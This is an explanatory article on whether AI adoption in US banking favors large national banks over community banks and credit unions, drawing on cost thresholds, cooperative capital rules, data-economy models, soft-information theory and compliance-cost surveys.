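# Does AI adoption favor large incumbents over small cooperative and community institutions?

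## Small institutions, large rivals and how each obtains AI

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether borrowers will repay, flag stolen cards and draft letters to customers. Large lenders have an advantage in adopting it because preparing data, satisfying regulators and hiring specialists cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one. But small lenders can rent capable AI models over the internet and pay only for what they use, which reduces that advantage. The balance between these effects matters most to community banks, credit unions and similar local or member-owned institutions, some of whose rivals are thousands of times their size. Most of the evidence comes from US banking, where regulators publish accounts for every institution, and it is less certain to apply to cooperatives in other countries or industries.

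### Adoption, gains and market share

An incumbent is an established firm with a large market share, which in US banking mostly means the few largest national banks. Asking whether AI favors incumbents combines three questions: who adopts AI, who gains from it through lower costs or better decisions, and whose market share changes as a result. Writers on the subject often confuse them, most easily by citing a survey of AI use as if it measured benefit.

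Adoption rates can hide large differences in how much lenders save, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI tool for processing loans costs any lender $300,000 a year to connect, check and supervise, and cuts loan-processing costs by 5%. A national bank that spends $400 million a year on processing loans saves $20 million, or $19.7 million after paying for the tool. A community bank that spends $10 million saves $500,000, or $200,000 after paying for the tool. A credit union that spends $6.2 million saves only $10,000 after paying for it. If all three adopt the tool, the adoption rate in a survey would be 100%, but the national bank would have lowered its costs by 4.9%, the community bank by 2% and the credit union by less than 0.2%.

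If the national bank uses its saving from AI to cut loan rates, some borrowers will move to it and its market share will grow, though those who picked their lender because they know the branch manager may stay. Borrowers have no reason to move if the bank keeps the saving as profit.

The $300,000 in the example is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however many loans the lender processes. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, in this case one more loan processed with the tool, and the example assumes it is zero. The fixed cost works out to 30 cents a loan for a lender that processes a million loans and $300 a loan for one that processes a thousand. Economists use the term economy of scale for this fall in average cost as output grows. An adoption threshold is the size above which a technology saves an organization more than it costs. In the example, the threshold is $6 million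 a year in loan-processing spending, and a lender that spends less would lose money on the tool.

*The Credit Union System* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a real threshold of this kind. Credit unions with less than $10 million in assets are unlikely to expand much into business lending, because they would make too few loans to justify the cost of the systems for judging them.

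*Survey Results* (2026), by Wolf & Company, a consultancy with its own AI practice, found that every community bank it surveyed was using AI. For 30% of them, that meant only occasional ad hoc use or features included in a vendor's product. The survey therefore counts banks as AI users even where AI may have changed very little about how they work.

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000. A town where three lenders hold 50%, 30% and 20% of deposits scores 2,500 plus 900 plus 400, or 3,800. If the largest lender grows to 56% and the others shrink to 27% and 17%, the index rises to 4,154. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so very small firms barely affect the index. A hundred institutions that each hold 0.1% of a market add one point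 in total. If all hundred closed, nearly all of the change in the index would depend on which firms gained their customers.

### Community banks, credit unions and national banks

A community bank is a small, locally focused bank. Surveys and policy papers often define it as one with less than $10 billion in assets, as in Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, also considers what a bank does and where. Under the rules in FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* for the end of 2025, a community bank must hold more than a third of its assets as loans and fund more than half of its assets with core deposits, meaning ordinary domestic deposits not obtained through a broker. It may have at most 109 offices, in no more than three states and two large metropolitan areas. The FDIC waives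 these limits for banks with less than $2.30 billion in assets, and it excludes specialists such as credit card banks whatever their size. The two definitions cover mostly the same banks, but one with $12 billion in assets and a compact local network can pass the FDIC's test and still be too large for a survey that uses the $10 billion limit.

Under the FDIC's definition, community banks made up 90% of insured institutions in 2025 and earned about a tenth of the industry's profit, $29.9 billion out of $295.6 billion. Like other companies, they belong to shareholders, may serve any customer, and can raise money by selling new shares, although a small bank whose stock does not trade on an exchange may struggle to find buyers.

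A credit union is a non-profit financial cooperative owned by its members, who are also its depositors and borrowers. Each member has one vote in electing the volunteer board, regardless of how much money they keep there. Members must share a "common bond", which may be an employer, an association or a place. According to an older Treasury Department document, *Comparison of Depository Institution Powers and Regulatory Requirements*, national banks may serve anyone, while federal credit unions may serve only people within their field of membership who join. Congress also caps the interest rates that credit unions may charge and the amount that most of them may lend to businesses. In return, credit unions pay no federal income tax on their profits.

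Most credit unions are small. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises and insures them, counted 4,250 credit unions in March 2026, of which only 748 had more than $500 million in assets (*Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary*, 2026). The whole system had 145.8 million members and $2.48 trillion in assets.

"National bank" has two meanings. In law, it is a bank chartered by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator. Many of these banks are small, since the office supervised 673 commercial banks at the end of 2025 and only about 500 US banks of any kind have more than $2.5 billion in assets. In ordinary speech, and in most arguments about AI and competition, a national bank is one with customers across the whole country, and these banks are the incumbents. Sixteen banks with more than $250 billion each held $15.2 trillion at the end of 2025,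 about 60% of the industry's assets. The largest, JPMorgan Chase Bank, had $4.09 trillion in mid-2026, according to EconoMonitor's *US banks by total assets, Q2 2026* (2026). That is about 65% more than the assets of all US credit unions combined.

### Why a credit union cannot sell shares

A bank can pay for a large project by using its profits, borrowing, or selling new shares to investors. It never has to repay the money from a share sale, and the buyers accept the risk in exchange for a vote and a claim on future profits. A cooperative cannot sell shares of this kind. Its members' "shares" are deposits, which they can withdraw. An outside investor could buy neither a larger vote nor a claim on profits, since each member has one vote and the profits belong to the membership. Congress describes credit unions in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* as cooperatives that issue no capital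 stock and "must rely on retained earnings to build net worth". Retained earnings are past profits that an institution has kept, and net worth is its assets minus what it owes.

The restriction matters because regulators measure net worth against assets. A credit union needs a ratio of at least 7% to count as well capitalized. Below 6%, it must submit a recovery plan and can generally grow only under that plan. *How banks and credit unions accumulate capital*, published by the trade association Utah's Credit Unions, gives the example of a credit union at the 7% line whose member wants to deposit $500,000. The credit union would need another $35,000 of retained profit to keep its ratio. If it cannot earn that much within the year, it turns the deposit away, whereas a bank could sell stock. Credit union representatives similarly complained to the House Financial Services Committee in 2011 that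 deposits can arrive suddenly but earnings build up only over time.

Money that a credit union spends on AI software and staff can't be added to its retained earnings. The median credit union was earning 0.66% on its assets in early 2026. At that rate, a credit union with $200 million in assets makes $1.32 million a year, and a $1 million AI project would use up about three quarters of it. A bank the size of JPMorgan Chase Bank, earning the industry's average return for 2025, would make about $49 billion, and the same project would use up about 0.002% of it. Critics quoted in CU Times' *Why Alternative Capital* (2008) argued that the rule also makes managers hesitate over new products, because they value a dollar of retained earnings more than one they could replace by other means. This explanation is plausible, but the critics were campaigning to change the rule.

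Their case has weakened since then. NCUA's *Subordinated Debt* (2021) allowed low-income, complex and new credit unions to count certain long-term borrowing as regulatory capital ("complex" now means above $500 million in assets). Some 56% of credit unions are designated low-income, so most could in principle use this route, though they would have to repay the debt with interest out of the same earnings. Credit unions as a whole also have spare capital. Their overall net worth ratio was 11.24% in March 2026, which is about $105 billion more than the 7% line requires, though individual institutions share that surplus unevenly. They also have no outside stockholders to pay, whereas banks paid $234.6 billion in dividends in 2025, nearly four fifths of their profit. Part of that went only to parent companies, since holding companies own most banks, as the Congressional Research Service notes.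 The cooperative form therefore makes a large, sudden investment hard but is much less of an obstacle to a modest annual expense, which is why the way an institution obtains AI matters so much.

### Building, renting and buying AI

Building means developing a model with the institution's own staff and data. Credit scoring is the classic task. The lender gathers records of past loans, marks which borrowers repaid, fits a model that links repayment to facts such as income and existing debts, and tests it on loans left out of the fitting. It then has to document the model for examiners and keep checking that it still works, and nearly all of this work costs the same however many loans the lender makes.

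Small lenders also have very few bad loans from which an AI model could learn to recognize others, and a bigger budget would not change that. The average credit union loan was $19,557 in early 2026, so a credit union with $100 million in loans has about 5,100 of them. If the credit union system's delinquency rate of 0.85%, which is measured by value, also applies to the number of loans, about 43 are in arrears at any time.

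An institution that rents AI uses a general model that an AI company has already trained and runs in the cloud. The customer usually pays by the amount of text processed or by the number of staff with access. A typical use is drafting documents, such as a credit memo based on figures a loan officer supplies. The AI company spreads the high cost of training over all its customers, so a credit union with ten employees can use the same model as a bank with 200,000. Institutions can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers.

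An institution that rents AI still bears some fixed costs. Someone must read the contract, decide which customer data the vendor may receive, train the staff and check the AI's drafts. Such burdens concern community bankers, who ranked technology implementation and costs second among their internal risks, after cybersecurity, in the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026).

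The remaining route is to buy AI inside a supplier's product, often without setting out to buy AI. Most small institutions run on software from outside firms, above all from a core processor, the company that operates a bank's central account and transaction system. When such a firm adds a fraud detection model, its clients receive it with an update or for an extra fee. A supplier that can pool transactions from many clients sees far more fraud than any one of them, which partly solves the shortage of examples. CSI (2026), which sells banking software, surveyed 252 leaders of financial institutions and found that fraud detection was among their priority uses for AI.

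Buying AI from a vendor is convenient, but it gives the client less control. The client cannot easily inspect the model, adjust it to local customers or move it to another supplier. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), bankers warned the American Bankers Association that avoiding AI altogether would leave them more dependent on vendors and erode their own expertise. Getting all their AI from vendors seems to carry much the same risk.

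Large banks use all three routes and, like small institutions, rent some of their AI. In KPMG's *2026 Banking Technology Survey* (2026), 69% of large banks named their cloud provider as a source of concentration risk, meaning reliance on too few suppliers or systems, and 53% named a vendor. The largest banks differ from other institutions because they can also build their own AI and add their own data and engineers to whatever they rent.

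### Predictive and generative AI

In banking, "AI" refers to two different technologies. Predictive machine learning takes in facts about a case and returns a number or a category, such as a 3% chance that a borrower will default or a warning that a card payment looks fraudulent. It learns from past cases with known outcomes, and a lender can measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with what later happens. Generative AI produces new text, code or images in response to a request. Its developers train it on vast amounts of general material before any bank uses it, so it can be useful to an institution with very little data of its own. Its errors are harder to count, because a credit memo it writes can be fluent and mostly right but wrong about one important figure.

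Much of the research on banks concerns predictive models, because lenders have used them for far longer than generative AI. Its findings may not apply to the newer tools. Evidence that lenders with more data make better credit decisions does little to show who benefits from a pre-trained drafting assistant. Cheap access to such an assistant also does not show that small lenders have caught up in credit scoring.

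Small lenders are supposed to be best at using what economists call soft information, which is difficult to pass on, such as a loan officer's judgment of a borrower's character. Hard information, such as a credit score, can be recorded and sent as numbers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, says in *Community banks and credit unions* that these institutions generally build their business on personal, long-term relationships. Soft information comes from such relationships, and the earliest credit unions relied on it almost entirely. According to the Congressional Research Service, their members knew one another and could watch both the lending decisions and the repayments. Predictive models use hard information, and the largest banks have the most of it. A generative model can also read a loan officer's notes, but it can use only what the officer wrote down.

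## What economic theory predicts about size and AI

Economists have several theories of how a technology like AI affects the advantage of size, and they differ on whether it increases or reduces that advantage. The simplest extends the loan-processing example above to a bank's whole business to find how large the bank must be before AI pays for itself.

### The adoption threshold

Suppose AI saves a bank an amount equal to a fraction s of its assets each year and costs F a year, whatever the bank's size. A bank with assets A should adopt it if sA exceeds F, which means A must exceed F/s. If AI saves 0.05% of assets and costs $2 million, the threshold is $4 billion, and fewer than 500 US banks are that large. If renting a model instead of building one cuts the cost to $100,000, the threshold falls to $200 million. The savings and cost figures are illustrative, not measured.

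For a bank with $300 million in assets, the $2 million version would cost about 67 basis points of assets a year, roughly the median credit union's entire return in early 2026. The rented version costs about 3.3 basis points, so the bank keeps 1.7 of the 5 basis points it saves, or $50,000 a year. If AI saved only 3 basis points, the $90,000 saving would not cover the rental.

Renting also adds fees that rise with use. If these fees equal 1 basis point of assets, the bank's saving drops to 4 basis points and the threshold rises to $250 million. With fees of 3 basis points, the threshold rises to $500 million. A supplier with few competitors has an incentive to raise its fees toward the full amount the customer saves, so the threshold depends on competition among suppliers as well as on technology.

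Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as capital that is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. He argues that it may therefore bring increasing returns to scale, where output grows proportionally more than inputs, and strengthen firms that develop or acquire superior systems. A bank that builds its own AI keeps those returns. When thousands of lenders rent the same model, the returns go to its developer, or to the lenders if developers compete on price. Concentration in AI development would therefore not necessarily lead to concentration in banking.

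### Why equal access can leave unequal advantage

A very large bank can supplement the AI that everyone can rent with a second layer of its own, such as models trained on its records and engineers who build AI into every step of a loan. Suppose this layer saves another 5 basis points of assets and costs $50 million a year. The threshold for breaking even on it is $100 billion in assets, far above the size of any community bank. The table gives the annual saving after costs, in basis points of assets, for three banks.

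| | $300 million bank | $10 billion bank | $1 trillion bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank must build its own AI for $2 million | 0 (does not adopt) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Each bank can rent AI for $100,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Each bank can rent, and the largest adds its own layer | 1.7 | 4.9 | 9.5 |

Cheap rental narrows the gap between the smallest and the largest bank from 5.0 to 3.3 basis points, and the second layer then widens it to 7.8, although all three banks use AI in both cases. The small bank still saves $50,000, but a rival could take its customers by cutting loan rates further than that saving allows the small bank to cut its own.

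The gap ends up wider than it was before rental only if the giant's own layer yields more than about 1.7 basis points after costs, which is what the small bank gained by renting. If that layer mostly repeats what the rented model already does, rental still narrows the gap.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) give a reason the second layer could be valuable. They argue that lasting advantage comes less from the AI model, which anyone can obtain, than from the records a company accumulates while using it. Emails, contracts and past negotiations can show why deals failed, and the company can use them to test and improve its AI. But Klein and Wieczorek expect specialized suppliers to build much of this advantage. If they are right, a small bank could rent part of the second layer too.

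### More customers, more data, better predictions

A bank's data could also widen its advantage over time, because more customers produce more data, more data improve the bank's predictions, and better predictions attract more customers. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) model this feedback loop in full in *A Model of the Data Economy*, building on a five-equation sketch they published with Roxana Mihet and Thomas Philippon in 2019.

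In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, each firm chooses a production technique without knowing which is best. The quality of its product falls with the squared distance between the chosen technique and the best one. A lender's technique, for example, might be the minimum credit score it accepts. The best technique has one component that drifts over time, which data help to predict, and another that is pure chance. Every sale yields some data about the drifting component, so a firm that produces more also learns more. The firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, is the precision of its forecast of the drifting component, defined as one divided by the average squared forecast error.

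When a firm has little data, a few more records improve its product considerably. The better product makes it worth producing more, which generates more records, so the firm has increasing returns. The same loop can keep a firm small, because a firm with little data earns little, so it produces little and collects little data. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this a poverty trap. A firm may escape by selling at a loss for a while to gather data, which is how they explain free apps, whose users provide data instead of money. A credit union would find this harder than a bank would, because it cannot sell stock to cover the losses.

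Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018), in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, apply a similar idea to investors. A large, old company has produced more data than a small, young one. Investors with fast computers can use those data to predict its profits, so they see its shares as less risky and accept a lower return. The company can then raise money cheaply and grow, which produces more data. Investors also prefer to study large companies because those companies make up more of their portfolios.

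Begenau and colleagues simulated two firms, one initially five times as large as the other, while investors' processing power grew by about 37% a year, in line with that of computer chips. The large firm's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, fell from around 50% of earnings per share to close to 1%. When the firms entered in 1980, the large one grew by an average of 39.5% a year over the first five years and the small one by 7.3%. When they entered in 2000, the large one grew by 59.9% a year and the small one again by 7.3%. The gap depended on both fast computers and scarce data about small firms. When the researchers froze processing power at its 1985 level, the two firms converged in size, and when they gave the small firm an unlimited data history, it soon caught up.

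The effect in real companies looks much smaller, if it exists at all. Among listed US companies, large firms' sales grew 1.4 percentage points a year faster than small firms' before 1980 and 2.4 points faster from 1980 to 2007. The corresponding gaps in the simulation were 32 and 53 points, and Begenau and colleagues conclude only that big data has the potential to matter. Their theory covers only firms that raise money by issuing shares, so it matters for credit unions indirectly, because a national bank with cheaper capital can spend more on AI.

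### Why more data may stop helping

The feedback loop weakens as data accumulate. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the average squared distance from the best technique equals 1/Ω plus the variance of the chance component. Raising Ω from 1 to 10 reduces this average by 0.9, while raising Ω from 10 to 100 reduces it by only 0.09. No amount of data removes the chance component. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore find that accumulating data has increasing returns only in the short run and diminishing returns in the long run, much as accumulating machinery does.

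How soon the returns to more data diminish depends on what the lender wants to know. Suppose 1% of borrowers default, and a lender estimates that rate from 5,000 past loans, about as many as a credit union with $100 million in loans would have. The standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error, is 0.14 percentage points. Five million loans would reduce it to 0.004 points, but that improvement would change few decisions.

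Now suppose each lender wants a separate default rate for each of 100 kinds of borrower. The credit union has 50 loans of each kind and a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the rate it is trying to estimate. The lender with five million loans has 50,000 of each kind and a standard error of 0.04 points. Machine-learning credit models make many such fine distinctions, so additional data can stay valuable to a large lender long after it has enough to answer simpler questions.

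Data also lose value with age, because the best technique changes over time. A national bank's loans from ten years ago may be of little use in assessing today's borrowers. But the bank also collects more new data every month than its small rivals do, so it keeps an advantage even as its older data lose value.

Pre-trained models are a more serious objection to the feedback argument. Data are non-rival, meaning that many firms can use the same records at once. A small bank that rents a pre-trained model starts with a large stock of knowledge it did not have to gather, and may never fall into the poverty trap. Renting works well for tasks that need general knowledge, such as summarizing a tax return, but badly when the answer depends on local conditions, such as whether the farmers of one county will repay their loans after a drought.

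Small lenders could also buy data or pool their own. Farboodi and Veldkamp allow firms to trade data but assume that a seller loses part of the value of the data it sells, partly to represent the market power it gives up. Without such a loss, every firm in their model would sell all its data to all the others. A national bank has little reason to sell its repayment records to competitors, but credit unions that serve different employers lose much less by sharing theirs. Begenau and colleagues leave open whether an intermediary could give small firms the data advantage of a large one. They point out that companies such as Amazon already help small businesses benefit from one another's data, but keep control of the data and charge for it.

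Farboodi and Veldkamp's model is also of limited use for understanding competition between banks of very different sizes. It assumes that each firm is too small to affect prices, and they leave imperfect competition and differences in firm size to later work. The model explains how a firm with little data can get stuck, but not how many customers it would lose to a bank with more data.

### Soft information and the advantage of small banks

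The best-known argument for small banks is about what loan officers learn but cannot prove. In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), Stein asks when a small firm run by one manager makes better investment decisions than a large hierarchy. His example is a loan officer in Little Rock who gets to know local business owners and may conclude that one of them is honest and hardworking, but cannot prove it in a report.

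An example with invented numbers shows why this favors a small bank. The officer has two units of money to lend and two applicants, each equally likely to run a good or a bad business. A good business returns 10 on one unit and 16 on two, and a bad business returns 2 on one unit. An officer who knows nothing about the applicants lends one unit to each and earns 12 on average. An officer who has investigated them lends both units to the good business when only one is good, and earns 14 on average, so the investigation is worth 2.

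If the officer runs an independent bank, the money will be there to lend and the effort pays off. In a large bank, head office may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move Little Rock's money there. If that happens half the time, the investigation is worth 1 on average, and the officer will put less work into it. But an independent bank cannot move money to Tulsa when Tulsa has better borrowers. In Stein's theory, small banks do better only where local investigation is valuable enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

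The result reverses when information is hard, meaning that head office can check it. A mortgage officer, for example, can send in the applicant's tax returns. Officers who can prove that their borrowers are good will get more money to lend, so they may investigate even harder than an independent banker would. Stein therefore expects large banks to do well in mortgages and small ones in loans that depend on judging the borrower.

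His theory is partly about layers of management, as well as size. When information is soft, each extra layer weakens the incentive to gather it, so a large bank with few layers could keep some of a small bank's advantage.

The evidence Stein gathered fits the theory, although it comes from the 1990s. When large banks bought small ones, lending to small businesses usually fell, and other banks in the same local market picked up many of the lost loans, which suggests that the borrowers were sound. Large banks also charged small businesses about one percentage point less than small banks did and asked for collateral about 25% less often, perhaps because they lent only to obviously safe businesses. The theory of Begenau and colleagues is consistent with this pattern, since no amount of computing power reveals much about a young business with few records.

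Large banks may also find AI harder to install. If each of a bank's computer systems needs a direct link to every other, ten systems need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950. Klein and Wieczorek argue that large firms' older systems and many internal dependencies make them slow to adapt as knowledge changes. In the threshold calculation, F therefore rises with size. But a bank with $1 trillion in assets that saves 5 basis points could spend $500 million a year on the work before AI became unprofitable, so F would have to be very large to cancel the advantage of scale. Complexity seems more likely to delay AI adoption at a national bank than to prevent it.

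### Could AI take over the loan officer's judgment?

AI could weaken the small bank's advantage by hardening soft information. In one version of Stein's theory, a loan officer can document private impressions so that head office can verify them, but this leaves less effort for investigating borrowers. Stein warns that large banks may end up with well-documented reports that contain little of value. With AI, documentation takes much less effort. Software can transcribe a meeting, take figures from invoices and compare a shop's daily card receipts with those of similar shops.

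Stein expected earlier technology to have this effect. He cited Petersen and Rajan's finding that the average distance between small firms and their banks grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s. They took this as a sign that lenders were relying more on hard information. Stein wrote that if the trend continued, small banks' advantage in small-business lending should shrink.

Information is soft in Stein's sense when only the person who gathered it can verify it, so writing an impression down does not make it hard. In his model, loan officers always want more money to lend, so head office cannot trust their praise of a borrower. An AI-written memo about the borrower's honesty has the same problem, and head office has even less reason to believe it if every officer can produce a persuasive memo in a minute. AI hardens information only when it uses records that the officer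 cannot influence, such as card receipts. Small banks should therefore lose their advantage first with businesses that leave detailed digital records, and last with start-ups and firms whose prospects depend mainly on the owner's character.

AI could also help small lenders make better use of soft information. A manager who both meets the borrower and approves the loan does not have to justify the decision to a head office, although examiners will still want to see the reasons for it. Suppose a loan takes ten hours of an officer's time, six of them spent on paperwork. If AI halves the paperwork, the officer can spend seven hours getting to know the business instead of four. AI would also bring the bank's financial analysis closer to the standard of its large rivals, which lack its local knowledge. If the bank uses the time saved to cut staff instead, it will lower its wage bill but know its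 borrowers no better.

### The Headless Firm

Klein and Wieczorek argue that AI will change what size makes sense for a firm. They build on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation that firms grow when managing work internally is cheaper than buying it from others. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could make buying cheaper. If all outside services connect through one shared standard, a hundred services need a hundred connections instead of the 4,950 needed to link every pair directly. A firm could then buy most of its work from small specialists. Klein and Wieczorek call such a firm "headless" because the interface people use is separate from the services that do the work.

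Connecting services costs money, and so does checking the results. The argument holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of services involved. The saving disappears when the services' records must match, as when a payment has to leave one account and arrive in another, because the number of checks then grows with the number of pairs of services.

AI also makes it cheaper to manage people inside a firm, which favors large firms. Information gets lost as it passes up through layers of managers. If each of five layers passes on 90% of what it receives, 59% reaches the top. If AI raised each layer's figure to 97%, 86% would reach the top. Klein and Wieczorek think cheaper buying from outside the firm will matter more than cheaper management in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software, because a specialist can spread the cost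 of keeping up over hundreds of clients. They expect firms to grow where knowledge is stable, as in routine transaction processing.

Compliance is on Klein and Wieczorek's list of fast-changing fields, so a community bank might buy the monitoring of new rules from a specialist. But two of their exceptions cover much of what a bank does. They expect AI agents to help only at the margins of core ledgers, the systems that record who owns what, and they say heavy compliance burdens in finance set a minimum size for firms.

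Where the theory does apply, Klein and Wieczorek expect a few huge coordinating companies and many tiny specialists, with mid-sized firms squeezed between them. The mid-sized firms would survive by accepting responsibility for results, which AI agents cannot do. Community banks already sell something like this when a local banker stands behind a decision. The cost of errors does not fall with the price of computing. An AI draft that costs ten cents but has a 0.5% chance of causing a $40,000 loss has an expected loss of $200. Lenders bear that expected loss on each loan, so it does not favor large banks the way a fixed cost does, although a large bank can absorb a single bad loan more easily.

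Klein and Wieczorek also warn that whoever controls the connections between services could become a gatekeeper and charge accordingly. Small banks already depend on their core processors in a similar way.

Klein and Wieczorek have not tested their theory against data on firm sizes, and they assume the crucial condition about checking costs. They also founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for AI agents in business. For banking, their exceptions are more convincing than their general prediction.

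### Predictions that separate the theories

A growing market share for national banks would not by itself show that AI favors incumbents. The top 5% of listed US companies had already raised their share of revenue from 57% to 67% in the decades before 2018, according to Begenau and colleagues. The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about particular banks, tasks and borrowers than in what they imply about market share.

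| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs outweigh cheap rental | Adoption rises with size, and small adopters save little after costs | Small adopters cut their costs by as large a percentage as big ones |
| Cheap rental outweighs fixed costs | As prices fall, smaller and smaller institutions adopt, and cost gaps narrow | Prices fall but small institutions still do not adopt |
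| Large banks benefit from a second layer of their own | Adoption rates converge while gaps in costs or loan losses widen | The gaps narrow once everyone rents similar models |
| Data feedback | Lenders with more customers improve faster at prediction, and small lenders that pool data keep up | Accuracy stops rising with customer numbers at a modest size |
| AI hardens soft information | Large banks win small businesses with good digital records and lend to them from farther away | Small banks keep these borrowers after large banks adopt AI |
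| AI helps small lenders use soft information | Small adopters lend more to young businesses without higher losses | Small adopters shift toward borrowers who already have good credit scores |
| The Headless Firm | Banks buy more from specialists, each new supplier costs about the same to connect, and mid-sized banks lose ground | Connection costs rise with the number of suppliers |

High fixed costs and a shortage of data could each explain low AI adoption among small banks, but the type of AI can help distinguish between them. A shortage of data limits only tools that learn from the bank's own records. If small banks lag in using AI for credit scoring but not for drafting text, a shortage of data is the more likely obstacle.

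Mid-sized banks provide another test. In the threshold calculation, a bank with $10 billion in assets gains almost as much from rented AI as a giant does, whereas Klein and Wieczorek expect mid-sized firms to struggle. Researchers need to group banks by their size before they adopted AI, because a bank that is growing for other reasons may also buy more AI, and comparing sizes afterward would wrongly credit AI with that growth.

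## What data, compliance, staff and model access cost by size

The main costs of adopting AI are data, compliance, staff and model access. Compliance is the best documented, because state regulators have surveyed community banks about it for more than a decade.

### Compliance costs at community banks

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, asked banks how much they spent on regulatory compliance in 2014. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely analyzed the 469 usable responses, out of 974, in the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016). All 469 came from banks with no more than $10 billion in assets. They compared each bank's compliance spending with its noninterest expense, which covers all costs except interest, such as salaries and premises.

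Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their noninterest expense. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%. Staff accounted for more than 60% of compliance spending in every size group. Only legal fees made up about the same share of expenses at banks of all sizes.

Neglect does not seem to explain why larger banks spend relatively less on compliance. The three economists looked at confidential ratings in which examiners judge how well a bank's managers control risk and follow the law, and found that larger banks tended to have slightly better ratings.

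The larger banks spent about 11 times as much on compliance as the smallest, while their total noninterest expenses were roughly 33 times as large. If costs follow that pattern, a bank that doubles in size pays about 60% more for compliance. The 2014 figures suggest that compliance costs are partly fixed, but that a large part grows with the bank. CSBS economist Thomas Siems and his colleague Nathan Ross put more weight on the fixed part, writing that regulatory costs "behave more like a fixed overhead cost than a variable one", as Williams (2025) reported in ABA Banking Journal.

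The gap in compliance spending between small and larger banks was narrower in a later St. Louis Fed report, which combined surveys from 2014 to 2016 and covered more than 1,000 banks. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance made up nearly 10% of noninterest expense at the smallest banks and just over 5% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets. The ratio was about two to one, compared with three to one for 2014 alone.

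Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, compared the smallest quarter of banks with the largest quarter in surveys over ten years. In 2024, these were banks below $188 million and banks above $922 million. Each year, the smallest banks attributed between 11.0% and 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, and the largest between 5.6% and 9.6%. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points in 2023 to 8.2 points in 2019. It was wider for consulting costs, with the smallest banks attributing roughly 50% to 64% to compliance and the largest 19% to 30%, according to Independent Banker's *CSBS* (2025).

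Compliance costs show little sign of falling. CSBS (2025) surveyed 268 banks and found no substantial change from earlier trends. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Provo, Utah, told CSBS that his bank's compliance costs had risen by about 62% in five years, with software costs rising faster than labor costs. He hoped that AI would slow the increase. If it does, small banks would have a compliance reason to adopt AI, though adopting it also adds compliance costs.

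The figures in these surveys are bankers' own estimates, and bankers who want lighter regulation have a reason to overstate them. Only about a tenth of US banks respond, and they choose whether to take part. Banks' financial statements, which are harder to exaggerate, offer some support for the survey results. Siems cites a 2016 study by Cyree of bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, their pretax returns and loans per employee fell while their salary costs rose, and small banks moved resources from lending and technology to compliance staff. But the study does not show whether large banks fared any better.

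The surveys also include no banks with more than $10 billion in assets. They therefore compare small banks with medium-sized ones and leave out the national banks, which face additional rules because of their size.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), however, found that across the whole economy the burden was heaviest for mid-sized firms. It estimated compliance costs without asking firms about them, by combining records of the occupations at each workplace from 2002 to 2014 with data on the tasks each occupation performs. Regulatory work took up an average of 1.34% of the wage bill, and this share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

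If a community bank has one employee for every $7 million in assets, a bank with 500 employees would have about $3.5 billion. Banks that size have some of the lightest burdens in the CSBS surveys, but would be near the peak in the pattern Trebbi and colleagues found.

Both results could be right. Many US laws exempt the smallest employers, so a restaurant with ten staff is exempt from rules that apply to one with 100, but a bank with ten staff still needs a charter, regular examinations and controls against money laundering. Trebbi and colleagues also count only a firm's own employees, which understates the burden on small firms that pay outside consultants for compliance work. The bank surveys are therefore the better guide for small banks. But given the broader study, their downward slope may not hold in every industry, and a mid-sized cooperative outside banking may not have an advantage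 over a tiny one.

### The cost of checking AI models and suppliers

AI adds compliance work, mostly in two tasks. One is validating a model, which means checking that it suits its purpose and continues to work. For a credit-scoring model, someone other than its developer reviews the method and data, tests the model on loans that were not used to build it, and later compares its predictions with borrowers' actual repayments. The reviewer also records the model's limits and who may override it.

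Small lenders have few bad loans, which makes it hard for them to train a model and to validate one. If a model predicts three defaults among 100 loans and four occur, the lender learns almost nothing about the model's accuracy. It could wait years for enough defaults or rely on tests the supplier ran on other lenders' customers.

The formal US rules on validating models are light for small banks. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced guidance on model risk that dated from 2011, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, three times the usual limit for a community bank, though it may still matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the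 Currency (OCC), examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance. The OCC had clarified in 2025 that its guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year. The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, did not join in issuing the new guidance.

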